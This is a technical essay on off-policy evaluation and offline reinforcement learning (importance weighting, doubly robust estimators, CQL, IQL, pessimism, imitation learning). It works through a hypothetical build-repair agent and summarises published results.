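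Combining the direct method with weighting, as the doubly robust method does, usually helps in practice. Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets, in which the right answer to every example is known, and turned them into logs by revealing only whether one randomly chosen answer to each example was correct. They then estimated a classifier's true error rate from these logs, 500 times for each dataset. The direct method was badly biased because its linear model fitted the data poorly. Weighting and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less.

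None of this helps with the lock file, because the log contains no deletions. Suppose the model predicts that deletion works nine times out of ten. For the policy that edits 80% of the time and deletes the file 20% of the time, the model's estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. Deletion contributes nothing to the correction, so the doubly robust estimate is also 0.66. If the model predicted one in ten, it would be 0.50. In the formula for the bias, π₀ is zero for deletion, so all of the model's error remains. The calculated standard error would be only 1.3 points in either case, because it reflects only the noise in the logged edits.

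The average of the weights can reveal missing coverage. It is about 1 when the support condition holds, but 0.8 for the 80/20 policy, because a fifth of that policy's actions are missing from the log. Self-normalising hides this shortfall by dividing by 0.8. The estimate becomes 0.48/0.8 = 0.60, which is the success rate of always editing, and an analyst who didn't check the average first would mistake it for the success rate of the 80/20 policy.

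### Several steps in a row

For a task with several steps, the analyst can compare the probabilities of whole trajectories. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the environment's part, which is the same under both policies:

weight of a trajectory = [π(a₀|s₀)/π₀(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁)] × …

The analyst can therefore evaluate a policy without a model of the environment. Statisticians value this method mainly because it relies on few assumptions, the most important being that the logging probabilities are correct.

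Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh improved the method in 2000 with *per-decision* weights. A reward at step 3 can't depend on what the agent does at step 4, so they multiplied each reward only by the ratios up to its step. The later ratios average 1, so including them only adds noise. This change doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end of the task, such as when an agent passes or fails a final set of tests.

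The product of ratios becomes extremely uneven as tasks get longer. If the half-and-half policy has the same weights at every step, the average squared weight is 2.78 raised to the number of steps.

| Steps | Average squared weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 5 | 165 | 6 |
| 10 | 27,000 | 0.04 |

At ten steps, about 35% of the logged trajectories consist only of edits, and each has a weight of 0.003. The most common kind of trajectory under the new policy has five edits and five reruns. This kind makes up a quarter of the new policy's trajectories but only about 1.5 in every 1,000 logged ones, so each of those logged trajectories has a weight of 165. The company would need nearly ten million logged trajectories to get back to an effective sample size of 360. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon" in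 *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, where "horizon" means the length of the task.

The curse is much weaker for small changes. If the logged policy edits 90% of the time and reruns 10%, a new policy that edits 85% and reruns 15% has an average squared weight of 1.028 per step. Over fifty steps this compounds to about 4, so 1,000 logged trajectories are still as informative as around 250 collected with the new policy. Trajectory weights can therefore be reliable for quite long tasks after small adjustments to an agent, but usually not after replacing it with a different model.

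### Predicting what comes later

The direct method also extends to longer tasks. It needs a function Q̂(s,a), the predicted total reward from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. *Fitted Q evaluation* learns this function backwards, starting with a model trained on the rewards of the last step. For each earlier step, it trains on the logged reward plus the model's prediction for whatever the target policy would do next.

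Suppose the build agent gets a second attempt if its first one fails, with the same success rates both times. The half-and-half policy succeeds on 45% of second attempts. The chance of repairing the build within two attempts is therefore 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.615 if the agent reruns first, and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.78 if it edits first. The policy's overall chance is the average of the two, about 0.70.

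This method can use single steps from many trajectories, so the log doesn't need a trajectory that resembles the target policy from beginning to end. Its weakness is that errors in Q̂ also spread to the estimates for earlier steps. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data, which makes the estimate hard to trust. If the target policy would delete the lock file on the second attempt, the training target for the first attempt includes a prediction that hasn't been tested against any record.

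Jiang and Li combined the two approaches by applying the one-step correction at every step, starting from the last:

V(t) = V̂(sₜ) + w × [ r + γ × V(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) ].

V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's actions, w is the ratio for this step alone, and V(t+1) is the corrected estimate from the next step. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision weighting.

A single trajectory shows the benefit of the doubly robust method. Suppose the model again predicts that reruns work half the time, and so estimates the policy's chance of success over two attempts at about 0.80 instead of 0.70. In the trajectory, a rerun fails and then an edit works. The weights for the two steps are 5 and 0.556, so plain weighting would count this success as 2.78 successes. The doubly robust method starts at the second step with the model's estimate of 0.55 and adds 0.556 × (1 −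 0.6), where 0.6 is the model's predicted chance that the edit works. The result is 0.77. This is so close to the 0.775 the model predicted for the first rerun that the first step's correction is tiny, and the trajectory contributes 0.78. Averaged over many trajectories, the corrections still bring the estimate down to the true 0.70, but no single trajectory affects it nearly as much as under plain weighting.

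In Jiang and Li's tests on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in driving an underpowered car up a hill, the doubly robust method beat both plain and self-normalised weighting for all four target policies. They also used the estimates to decide whether to replace a logging policy, accepting a new one only if a cautious lower estimate of its value was higher than the old policy's. Estimates from plain weighting were too noisy for a very different policy to pass this test, so the doubly robust method allowed larger changes and earned more reward. When they deliberately supplied bad candidate policies, the doubly robust method was about as safe as plain weighting.

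Thomas and Brunskill rewrote the estimator so that the task's length need not be known, and added a self-normalised version. They also combined that version with a purely model-based estimate, choosing the mixture to minimise the expected squared error. In their simulations, the mixture's squared error was often tens or hundreds of times smaller than that of earlier methods.

A good model alone can't remove the curse of horizon. Jiang and Li proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the state is the entire history so far and the analyst assumes nothing else about the environment. The limit contains the squared products of the ratios, multiplied by how unpredictably the environment responds. Their own estimator reaches this limit when Q̂ is perfect, so no unbiased estimator can have lower variance under the same assumptions. The limit is low in a very predictable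 environment, but reaching it still requires a nearly perfect model.

### Counting visits instead of trajectories

Long tasks become manageable under the further assumption that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future (the *Markov property*). How an agent reached a state then doesn't matter, so the analyst can compare how often the two policies visit it.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with states arranged in a circle, where one action moves the agent clockwise and the other anticlockwise. If the logging policy moves clockwise 90% of the time and the target policy moves anticlockwise 90% of the time, their trajectories look completely different, and after ten steps the average squared weight of a trajectory is above a billion. Yet in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the analyst can weight each reward by the target policy's probability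 of that one action divided by the logging policy's, which is either 9 or 0.11. The average squared weight then stays at about 8 however long the trajectory is.

In general the weight of a logged reward becomes

[d^π(s)/d^π₀(s)] × [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)],

where d^π(s) is how often policy π visits state s. If dependency conflicts make up 10% of the states in the log and would make up 20% under the new policy, the first ratio is 2 for those states. The second ratio covers only the action taken there. Nothing in the formula multiplies over the length of the trajectory.

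The second ratio is known from the policies, but the first has to be estimated because the log doesn't contain the new policy's visits. Liu and colleagues estimate it using the fact that, in the long run, how often a state is visited equals the total flow into it. They reweight the logged transitions with a candidate function for the ratio and check whether arrivals at each state match visits to it. They use a second function to look for mismatches, and adjust the candidate until the second function reveals none. If the second function is too simple to detect a mismatch, the estimated ratio may be wrong without anybody noticing.

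In *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Nathan Kallus and Masatoshi Uehara derived the smallest error that an estimator can achieve with a large log, excluding estimators that react wildly to undetectable changes in the data. This minimum generally grows exponentially with the length of the task if the Markov property doesn't hold, but only polynomially, for instance with the square of the length, if it does and the ratios of visit frequencies stay bounded.

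Their second paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), considers tasks that never end, in which later rewards count for less. Without the Markov property, evaluation is possible only if the policies are similar enough for this discounting to more than offset the growth of the weights. With the half-and-half policy's weights, a reward would have to lose more than 40% of its value at every step, compared with about 1.4% for the policy that edits 85% of the time.

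If the environment also follows the same rules at every moment, each step provides separate evidence. The squared error then shrinks with the total number of steps in the log, and one very long trajectory can be enough if the agent keeps moving through the full range of states. Kallus and Uehara's estimator for this case is doubly robust as well. It corrects Q̂ with errors weighted by visit frequency, and converges to the right answer if either Q̂ or the frequency ratio converges to its true value.

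This approach requires states that satisfy the Markov property. For a language agent, the safest choice of state is everything the agent has read and written, since any of it may affect what happens next. But then hardly any two trajectories share a state after the first few steps, so the ratio of visit frequencies becomes the ratio of trajectory probabilities, and the exponential growth returns. To avoid this, the analyst has to summarise the history, for example by the type of error and the number of attempts so far. If the summary leaves out something important, such as which fix the agent has already tried, the estimate may be precise but wrong. The support condition still applies, to states as well as actions.

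### Logs with deliberate randomness

Off-policy evaluation works best when someone plans for it before collecting the log. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, did this for the Yahoo! front page, where a program chose which news story to feature. For ten days in November 2009, a group of visitors saw stories picked at random from the 20 or so available at a time, which produced a log of some 40 million events.

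To evaluate a new policy, they went through the log one event at a time and kept only the events where the policy would have picked the story the visitor had seen. The new policy's estimated click rate was the rate among those events. This *replay* method is a simple case of self-normalised weighting. With 20 stories shown equally often, every match has a weight of 20 and every other event has a weight of zero.

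The team could check the results because Yahoo! was serving another group of visitors with a policy that always featured the story with the highest estimated click rate. The replayed click rates were very close to the live ones on each of the ten days, and for individual stories with more than 20,000 live views. They were close even though stories came and went, editors sometimes forced a story onto the page, and the same people visited repeatedly, all of which break the assumptions of the proof. To deal with repeat visits, the team counted consecutive views of the same story as one.

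They also compared three algorithms that kept learning from clicks. The forced stories changed the gap between replayed and live click rates from day to day, but by similar amounts for all three algorithms. So replay could show which algorithm was best even on days when the replayed click rates themselves were inaccurate.

This is strong evidence for the view, but the conditions were favourable. The task had one step and about 20 actions, the logging probabilities were known exactly, and the site had millions of visits a day. Even so, replay discards about 95% of the events. In a five-step task with 20 equally likely actions per step, only one trajectory in 3.2 million would match a given plan. Visitors in the random group also saw many stories that the site had reason to think they wouldn't like.

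A little randomness may be enough, however. Suppose the build company had let its agent delete the lock file in 5% of decisions, edit in 85% and rerun in 10%. A log of 1,000 decisions would contain about 50 deletions, and its effective sample size for the 80/20 policy would be about 640. Even if every deletion had failed, the company would have lost only about 30 repairs compared with editing those builds. The company would also have to record the probability of each action when the agent took it, because reconstructing the probabilities later introduces errors. These steps have to be taken before collection stops, so they can't help a developer who has inherited somebody else's log.

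### Whole responses as actions

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods on language models. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and evaluated five policies, each a different combination of model and instructions. One policy was deliberately unhelpful, and another was a clone of the logging policy. They treated each complete response as a single action and weighted it by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. They treated GPT-5's scores as the truth.

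A response of a few hundred words involves hundreds of small choices, so the weights behaved like those of a long trajectory. The effective sample size was below 1% of the log in the worst cases. Even for the clone, where every weight should have been 1, it was only 26%, so the calculated probabilities were also unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights until the effective sample size was above 80%, but when they used the smoothed weights to pick the better of two policies, they were still right only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

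This can happen with the build log. If the analyst caps the weight of a rerun at 1, the effective sample size for the half-and-half policy rises from 360 to 953. But the log still contains only 100 reruns, and the self-normalised estimate is now 0.55, ten points too high and close to the log's average. Smoothing makes the weights more equal without adding records of what the new policy would do. Landesberg and Narayan therefore also measured what share of the logged responses were typical of the new policy. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, the share was between 19% and 49%. They recommend relying on logged responses only when that share is at least 70%, which only near-copies of the logging policy reached.

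A version of the direct method did work. Each policy wrote new responses, a cheap judging model scored them, and a small sample of GPT-5's scores was used to correct the judge. This picked the better of two policies 94.4% of the time on average. Adding the logged responses in a doubly robust estimator gave 94.1%, so the log contributed nothing useful. The small sample also showed that the correction failed for one policy, the unhelpful one, whose corrected scores were 0.31 too high.

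These results support the statisticians' warnings about overlap more than their hopes for old logs. Landesberg and Narayan could avoid the overlap problem because a chatbot's response is easy to generate and has no effect until somebody reads it. They expect weighting to still work when outputs are short, the new policy is nearly the same as the old one, or the agent only chooses among a few tools.

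## The view that agents should stay close to logged actions

Suppose the company now wants an algorithm that uses the build log to find the best policy, which is the task of offline reinforcement learning. Searching for the best policy makes wrong predictions more dangerous. In the previous section, a model wrongly predicted that deleting the lock file would succeed 90% of the time, which spoiled the estimate for one policy. An algorithm that compares many policies will tend to select the ones that rely on such a prediction, because they look best. People who think agents should stay close to logged actions still want the agent to improve on the logging policy, but only by choosing among actions whose results are in the log.

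### How a wrong guess wins

Many offline algorithms build on *Q-learning*, which learns Q(s,a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each logged step from s to s′, it trains on the target

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

Fitted Q evaluation used the target policy's next action at this point. Q-learning uses whichever action has the highest prediction.

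If the build agent gets a second attempt when its first fails, and both attempts count equally (γ = 1), editing twice repairs 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84% of builds. Suppose the network predicts a value of 0.9 for deletion at either attempt. The maximum at the second attempt is then 0.9, so the estimated value of editing first is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.96. The resulting policy edits first and deletes if the edit fails. If deletion never works, this policy repairs 60% of builds, although its estimated success rate is 96%.

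Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. The network can overestimate or underestimate untried actions, but choosing the action with the highest prediction favours the overestimates. Suppose ten untried actions would each succeed 40% of the time, and the predictions for them have independent errors of about 0.15. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 0.63, which is higher than the 0.60 for editing.

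An agent that could act would delete the file, see the build fail and lower its prediction, but a fixed log contains no record that would correct the prediction.

Fujimoto and colleagues used DDPG, a standard algorithm at the time, to demonstrate the problem on a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents trained on the same records, but only one had chosen the recorded actions. The other did worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on an expert's log, it soon switched to actions the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates diverged.

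### Keeping untried actions out

The most direct remedy is to restrict the maximum to logged actions:

r + γ × max over a′ with (s′,a′) in the log of Q(s′,a′).

An agent that considers only the actions logged for a given state can't choose deletion where the log doesn't include it. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, when an action always has the same result in a given state and the log consists of whole trajectories, learning under this restriction finds the best policy that uses only logged actions. From any state in the log, that policy does at least as well as the logging policy.

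Continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, rarely match a logged action exactly. *Batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ) therefore trains a second network to imitate the logged actions. This network proposes n actions, BCQ may adjust each by up to Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ is behaviour cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and ordinary Q-learning when both are very large.

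BCQ matched or beat the logging policy in every test in the paper that introduced it, including one where that policy acted at random 30% of the time. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that, on logs from a single policy, the offline algorithms of the time failed to beat that policy.

For a language agent, it is also unclear which actions count as similar. The command "git clean -n" lists the files that Git would delete, and "git clean -f" deletes them. A network that judges similarity by text could treat the second as a small variation on the first.

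Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave all actions available but lower the values of those the log doesn't support. Their method, CQL, minimises

α × [average Q under μ − average Q of logged actions] + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

Here μ is a policy that favours actions with high current values, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If Q is a simple table, the solution for each logged action is

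Q(s,a) = target − α × [μ(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1].

The ratio is an importance weight, so actions that μ takes more often than the logging policy did lose value. For the policy that edits half the time and reruns half the time, with α = 0.1, the value of editing rises from 0.60 to 0.64 and the value of rerunning falls from 0.30 to −0.10. The policy's estimated value falls from 0.45 to 0.27. This drop is α times the amount by which the average squared weight exceeds one, or 0.1 × (2.78 − 1). CQL's penalty therefore depends on the same measure of mismatch that made the policy's estimates noisy in the previous section.

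No logged target keeps the estimated value of deletion from falling. If the network starts at 0.9 for deletion, training lowers that value until μ hardly ever chooses it. Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, a policy's estimated value is very likely to be no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers only the policy as a whole, so CQL can still overestimate a common action such as editing.

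A third method never asks for the value of an untried action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a value V(s) that they fit to the logged actions alone. Their method, IQL, chooses V to minimise the average of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when V is above Q and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, the loss weights errors in both directions equally, and V for the build log is the ordinary average, 0.57. At τ = 0.9, an error that puts V too low gets nine times the weight of one that puts it too high, and V rises to 0.596. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 0.60, the value of the best logged action. IQL then trains Q on r + γV(s′), which averages over the environment's random outcomes, so a few lucky reruns don't make rerunning look like a good action.

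IQL trains a policy by cloning the logged actions with weights exp(β × [Q(s,a) − V(s)]), where β controls how strongly it favours better actions. With τ = 0.9 and β = 10, the build agent would edit 99.4% of the time, up from 90% in the log, and would have no examples of deletion to copy.

### Subtracting a penalty for thin data

An action that appears in the log only a few times can also mislead an algorithm. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always earns ½, while each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If the log contains only one try of a bad action and that try earned 1, the action's average is 1, and an algorithm that picks the highest average will choose it.

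Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks with the number of examples, and then choose the action with the highest remaining score. This is called *pessimism*. For N examples of an action, the penalty is

b = √[ln(2A/δ) / (2N)],

where A is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance that some estimate is off by more than its penalty. For an action with no examples, they set the average to 0 and the penalty to 1. With three actions and δ = 0.05, the build log gives these scores:

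| Action | Examples | Average | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | 900 | 0.60 | 0.052 | 0.548 |
| Rerun the test | 100 | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.145 |
| Delete the lock file | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The agent edits, and it would still edit if a network supplied the guess of 0.9 for deletion, since 0.9 − 1 is negative. One successful deletion in the log wouldn't change this, because the penalty for a single example is 1.55. But if the log contained twenty deletions and eighteen had worked, deletion would score 0.554 and narrowly beat editing. A pessimistic agent can therefore move far from what the logger usually did if the evidence is good enough.

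For longer tasks, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty at every step, working backwards from the last:

Q̂(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + expected V̂ at the next state − Γ(s,a).

Γ is large where the log has little evidence about what follows an action. Because V̂ includes later penalties, an early action also loses value if it leads to unfamiliar states.

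A penalty based only on counts can be larger than necessary because it assumes the results are as variable as possible. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that a penalty based on the observed variance adapts better. If an action succeeded in 98 of 100 cases, the standard deviation of its results is about a quarter of the maximum, so the main part of its penalty can be about a quarter as large.

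### One good policy is enough

The main argument for pessimism is a guarantee with a short proof. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. Let a* be a good action and â the one the algorithm chooses. Then

true value of â ≥ score of â ≥ score of a* ≥ true value of a* − 2b(a*).

The first step holds because a score is an estimate minus its penalty, and the second holds because the algorithm picked the action with the highest score. The loss compared with a* is therefore at most twice the penalty for a*. If editing is the best action, the build agent loses at most 0.10, no matter how poor the data on the other actions are.

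Jin and colleagues proved the same for several steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur. Earlier theory often required the log to cover every policy the algorithm might consider. With pessimism, the log only needs to cover one good policy, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this coverage by dividing how often that policy visits each state-action pair by how often the pair appears in the log, then taking the largest ratio, C. In the build log, C is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for a policy that always edits, 10 for one that always reruns, and infinite for one that deletes.

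In a problem with one state, the loss shrinks at least as fast as √(C/N), up to logarithmic factors, where N is now the size of the whole log. The company would therefore need about nine times as many records to get the same guarantee relative to rerunning as relative to editing. If deletion is the best action, the theorem gives no guarantee relative to it, but the agent will still do nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers.

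Rashidinejad and colleagues also found a case where copying is better than pessimism. If there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half the log, the expected loss from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially with N. No single setting of their penalty is best for both these logs and logs where the best action is rare. With several states and one decision in each, this conflict disappears, and pessimism is close to the best possible method for both expert and mixed logs.

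### Joining parts of trajectories

In a task with several steps, an agent can beat every trajectory in its log without trying a new action. Suppose a successful repair adds 1 to the score and each step subtracts 0.1. In one logged trajectory, the agent reads the error report, which identifies the faulty package, but then edits the wrong file and fails, scoring −0.2. In another, it reruns the tests five times before reading the report, then fixes the package's version and succeeds, scoring 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. An agent that reads the report first and then fixes the version would score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

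Both trajectories pass through the state "faulty package identified". Q-learning assigns this state a value of 0.9 because, in the second trajectory, one more step repairs the build. In the first, reading the report leads immediately to this state, so reading it at the start is worth 0.8, and a policy that reads the report and then fixes the version earns 0.8. Researchers call this *stitching*. Developers who keep only successful trajectories would throw away the one in which the agent reads the report first.

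Kostrikov and colleagues compared their method with cloning on simulated robots. Their scores put random behaviour at about 0 and an expert at about 100, and for the mazes they are percentages of successful attempts. Averaged by type of task, the scores are:

| Tasks | Cloning the whole log | Cloning the best 10% of trajectories | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 51.9 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
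| Small mazes (2) | 50.1 | 56.5 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Larger mazes (4) | 0.0 | 5.3 | 36.4 | 57.1 |
| Kitchen tasks (3) | 51.5 | not reported | 48.2 | 53.3 |

On walking and running tasks, where many logs contained nearly optimal trajectories, cloning the best tenth of trajectories came close to the offline methods. The logs for the larger mazes contained few or no good complete routes, so an agent had to join pieces of several, and cloning almost always failed. On the kitchen tasks, the two approaches performed about equally well. These results are from 2021 and are a poor guide to the best scores today, but they show that offline reinforcement learning has an advantage over cloning when good behaviour is scattered across the log.

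Stitching requires trajectories to share states, but the full histories of language agents hardly ever do. To stitch trajectories here, the network would have to treat a history with five extra reruns as equivalent to one without them.

### When a large log is still too small

The guarantees so far assume that the algorithm can keep a table of states or that the environment has a simple, known form. Large problems need a *function approximator*, such as a neural network, that generalises between states. Whether a log of reasonable size is enough then depends on what the approximator can represent. One common assumption is that it can represent the true values of certain policies. A stronger one, *Bellman completeness*, is that it can also represent the training targets computed from any of its own predictions.

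The results below come from Che's tutorial, except the last two, which come from *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026). "Enough" means an amount of data that doesn't grow exponentially with the task's length or as a power of the number of states.

| The approximator can represent | The log covers | Form of the records | Enough? |
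|---|---|---|---|
| Values of every policy | All features, but not all policies | Any | No |
| Values of every policy | Every policy | Separate steps | No |
| Values of every policy | Every policy | Whole trajectories | Yes |
| All training targets | Every policy | Separate steps | Yes |
| Rewards and transitions, as linear functions of known features | One good policy | Whole trajectories | Yes |
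| Values of one policy | One good policy | Whole trajectories | No |
| The best policy's values and all training targets | One good policy | Either | No |
| The same, with a clear gap between the best and second-best actions | One good policy | Separate steps | Yes |

Wang, Foster and Kakade proved the first result. Small errors in the training targets can grow at each earlier step, and the amount of data needed grows like (d/2)^H for d features and H steps. With 20 features and ten steps, that is ten billion samples. The second result, by Foster and co-authors in 2022, relies on records of states that no policy could reach. Che compares these records to data from a cleaning robot that someone placed on a shelf. Whole trajectories solve this problem because they contain only states that the logging policy reached. Jia and co-authors proved in 2024 that representing only one policy's values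 isn't enough, since a learning algorithm has to evaluate other policies along the way.

In a construction by Liu, Snyder and Wei, recast here as a repair task, an agent starts by choosing one of two tools. After the first tool, the usual final step earns 1. After the second, the usual final step earns nothing, and there are two untried final steps, one of which earns 1 and the other −2. The log contains both tools equally often, but the usual final step is the only one it contains. The best policy is to pick the first tool and finish as usual, and the log covers that policy well.

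The agent has to work out which tool is which. Both conditions have the same best possible value, 1, so knowing the correct values doesn't help. The first tool earns a small immediate reward slightly more often, but detecting a difference of Δ takes about 1/Δ² records, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. The agent could instead look for a project that appears both in a record of the first step and in a separate record of what followed, but if there are enormously many projects, it will hardly ever find one. It has to guess, and loses about half a point on average. Having whole trajectories would solve this short version, but Liu, Snyder and Wei extend it to longer tasks where even that can be insufficient.

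The problem is solvable when there is a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, because the agent can then detect the difference. It is also solvable with a regularised objective, which rewards the agent for staying close to a reference policy as well as for completing the task. This second result supports the view that agents should stay close to logged actions, though the regularised objective helps partly because it is less demanding. Liu, Snyder and Wei also give the first guarantee on how much data CQL needs when it uses a function approximator instead of a table, six years after CQL was introduced.

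They also show that an algorithm can be pessimistic in the wrong way. Suppose one of two repairs always works and the other never does, but the log doesn't reveal which, while a third repair works 99% of the time. Some algorithms pick the possible world where the best achievable value is lowest, then choose the best action for that world. Here they would choose one of the first two repairs, because each possible world has one that always works, and risk choosing the one that never does. A safer rule chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the possible worlds, which is the third repair.

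### What caution costs

The obvious objection is that a cautious agent may never find a better action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered actions even if their true value is high. If deleting the lock file would repair 90% of builds, an agent that always edits misses 30 repairs in every 100 builds. Later training on the cautious agent's own log won't correct this, because that log won't contain deletions either.

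Caution can keep an agent from taking good actions even when they are in the log. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. One reason may be that CQL penalises a good policy more when good actions are rarer in the log. For a policy that always edits, the penalty is α × 1 if edits make up half the log, but α × 9 if they make up a tenth. The mixed logs may also have contained fewer expert examples, so the penalty may not explain the whole decline.

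A more practical objection is that someone has to choose α, τ and the other settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed IQL's settings and design choices one at a time, and five of the changes, including a higher τ and a different learning rate, each lowered its total score by 14% to 17%. But a higher τ was essential in the mazes, where Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9, compared with 0.7 for walking and running.

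Researchers usually compare settings by running the trained agents in a simulator. A hospital that can't test policies on patients instead has to rely on off-policy evaluation, which is least reliable for the policies that differ most from the log. A published score may therefore be higher than a team could get from the log alone. I think this is the harder objection to answer within offline learning, because a cautious algorithm isn't reliably cautious when its settings are badly chosen.

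### Starting offline and then practising

Supporters of offline learning can accept both objections and still train the agent on the log first, then give it a limited amount of practice. This approach is called *offline-to-online* or *hybrid* reinforcement learning.

Kostrikov and colleagues gave their agents a million further steps of practice. IQL's average success rate over the six mazes rose from 62% to 79%, and its average score on three tasks with a robotic hand rose from 13 to 41. CQL's average in the mazes rose from 25% to 39%, but in one maze it fell from 23% to zero. A simulator can run a million steps quickly, but a real robot that acts ten times a second would need about 28 hours, not counting resets and repairs.

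Zhang and Sinclair proved a guarantee for this combination in their linear model, even if the environment has changed somewhat since the log was collected. They measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses during practice compared with always following the best policy. Without a log, their bound on regret grows like √K over K attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts make the bound about ten times as large. Their algorithm keeps one estimate based only on practice and another that also uses the log, and relies on whichever is more accurate. Its regret bound is never worse than the bound for practice alone, and it grows more slowly than √K if the log is large and varied enough and the environment has changed little. The algorithm must be given an upper limit on how much the environment has changed.

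They also argue that pessimism isn't the best way to use a log if the agent will practice afterward. During practice, the agent can add the uncertainty term to its estimates instead of subtracting it, so that it tries actions that might be good. On the build log, editing would then score 0.60 + 0.052 = 0.652 and deletion 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent would delete the lock file. If deletion never works, its score falls below editing's after six failures, and the agent goes back to editing. The company would have lost about four repairs to learn that deletion doesn't work, which no amount of its old data could show. In a hospital, six failures could mean six harmed patients, so the cautious policy may be the best one available.

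## The view that an agent must act to learn recovery

A few failed deletions can teach a build agent to stop deleting lock files, but not how to repair a project whose lock file is already gone. The engineers' log has no examples of such repairs either. People who hold this view think the problem is general, because an expert's log contains the states that the expert's actions lead to. A learner makes different mistakes, which lead to states the expert avoided, and it has to visit those states to learn how to recover from them.

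### A van that only saw good driving

Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, could follow a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted to train the network on human driving instead, but warned that examples of accurate driving wouldn't be enough. It would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

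By 1990 Pomerleau had a version of his driving network that learned from about five minutes of a person's driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the road, so the camera hardly ever recorded how the road looks from near the edge. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how his software created the missing images. From each camera image, it produced 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it also calculated a steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The trained network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

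An agent can sometimes learn recovery without acting. This worked for Pomerleau because he could fill in what the recordings lacked. He used geometry to work out how the road would look from a metre to the left, and a simple steering rule to work out what a good driver would do there. But nobody has a formula for how a healthy software project would look after an agent deleted its lock file, or for the right next command.

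### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a cloned policy can lose this way. Their task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The policy's error rate, ε, is how often it chooses a different action from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

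T² × ε.

The proof is based on the policy's first mistake. Until then, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert visits. If εₜ is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that mistake, the policy may be in a state the log doesn't cover, and at worst it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. The expected extra loss is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T). The error rates average ε, so their sum is Tε and the bound is T²ε.

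For an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 100 steps, which is the whole task. We can calculate the expected loss exactly in two simple cases. If no mistake can be undone, the policy loses every step from its first mistake onwards. It loses step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and these probabilities add up to an expected loss of about 37 steps. If each mistake affects only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

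| Steps in the task | Steps lost if no mistake can be undone | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
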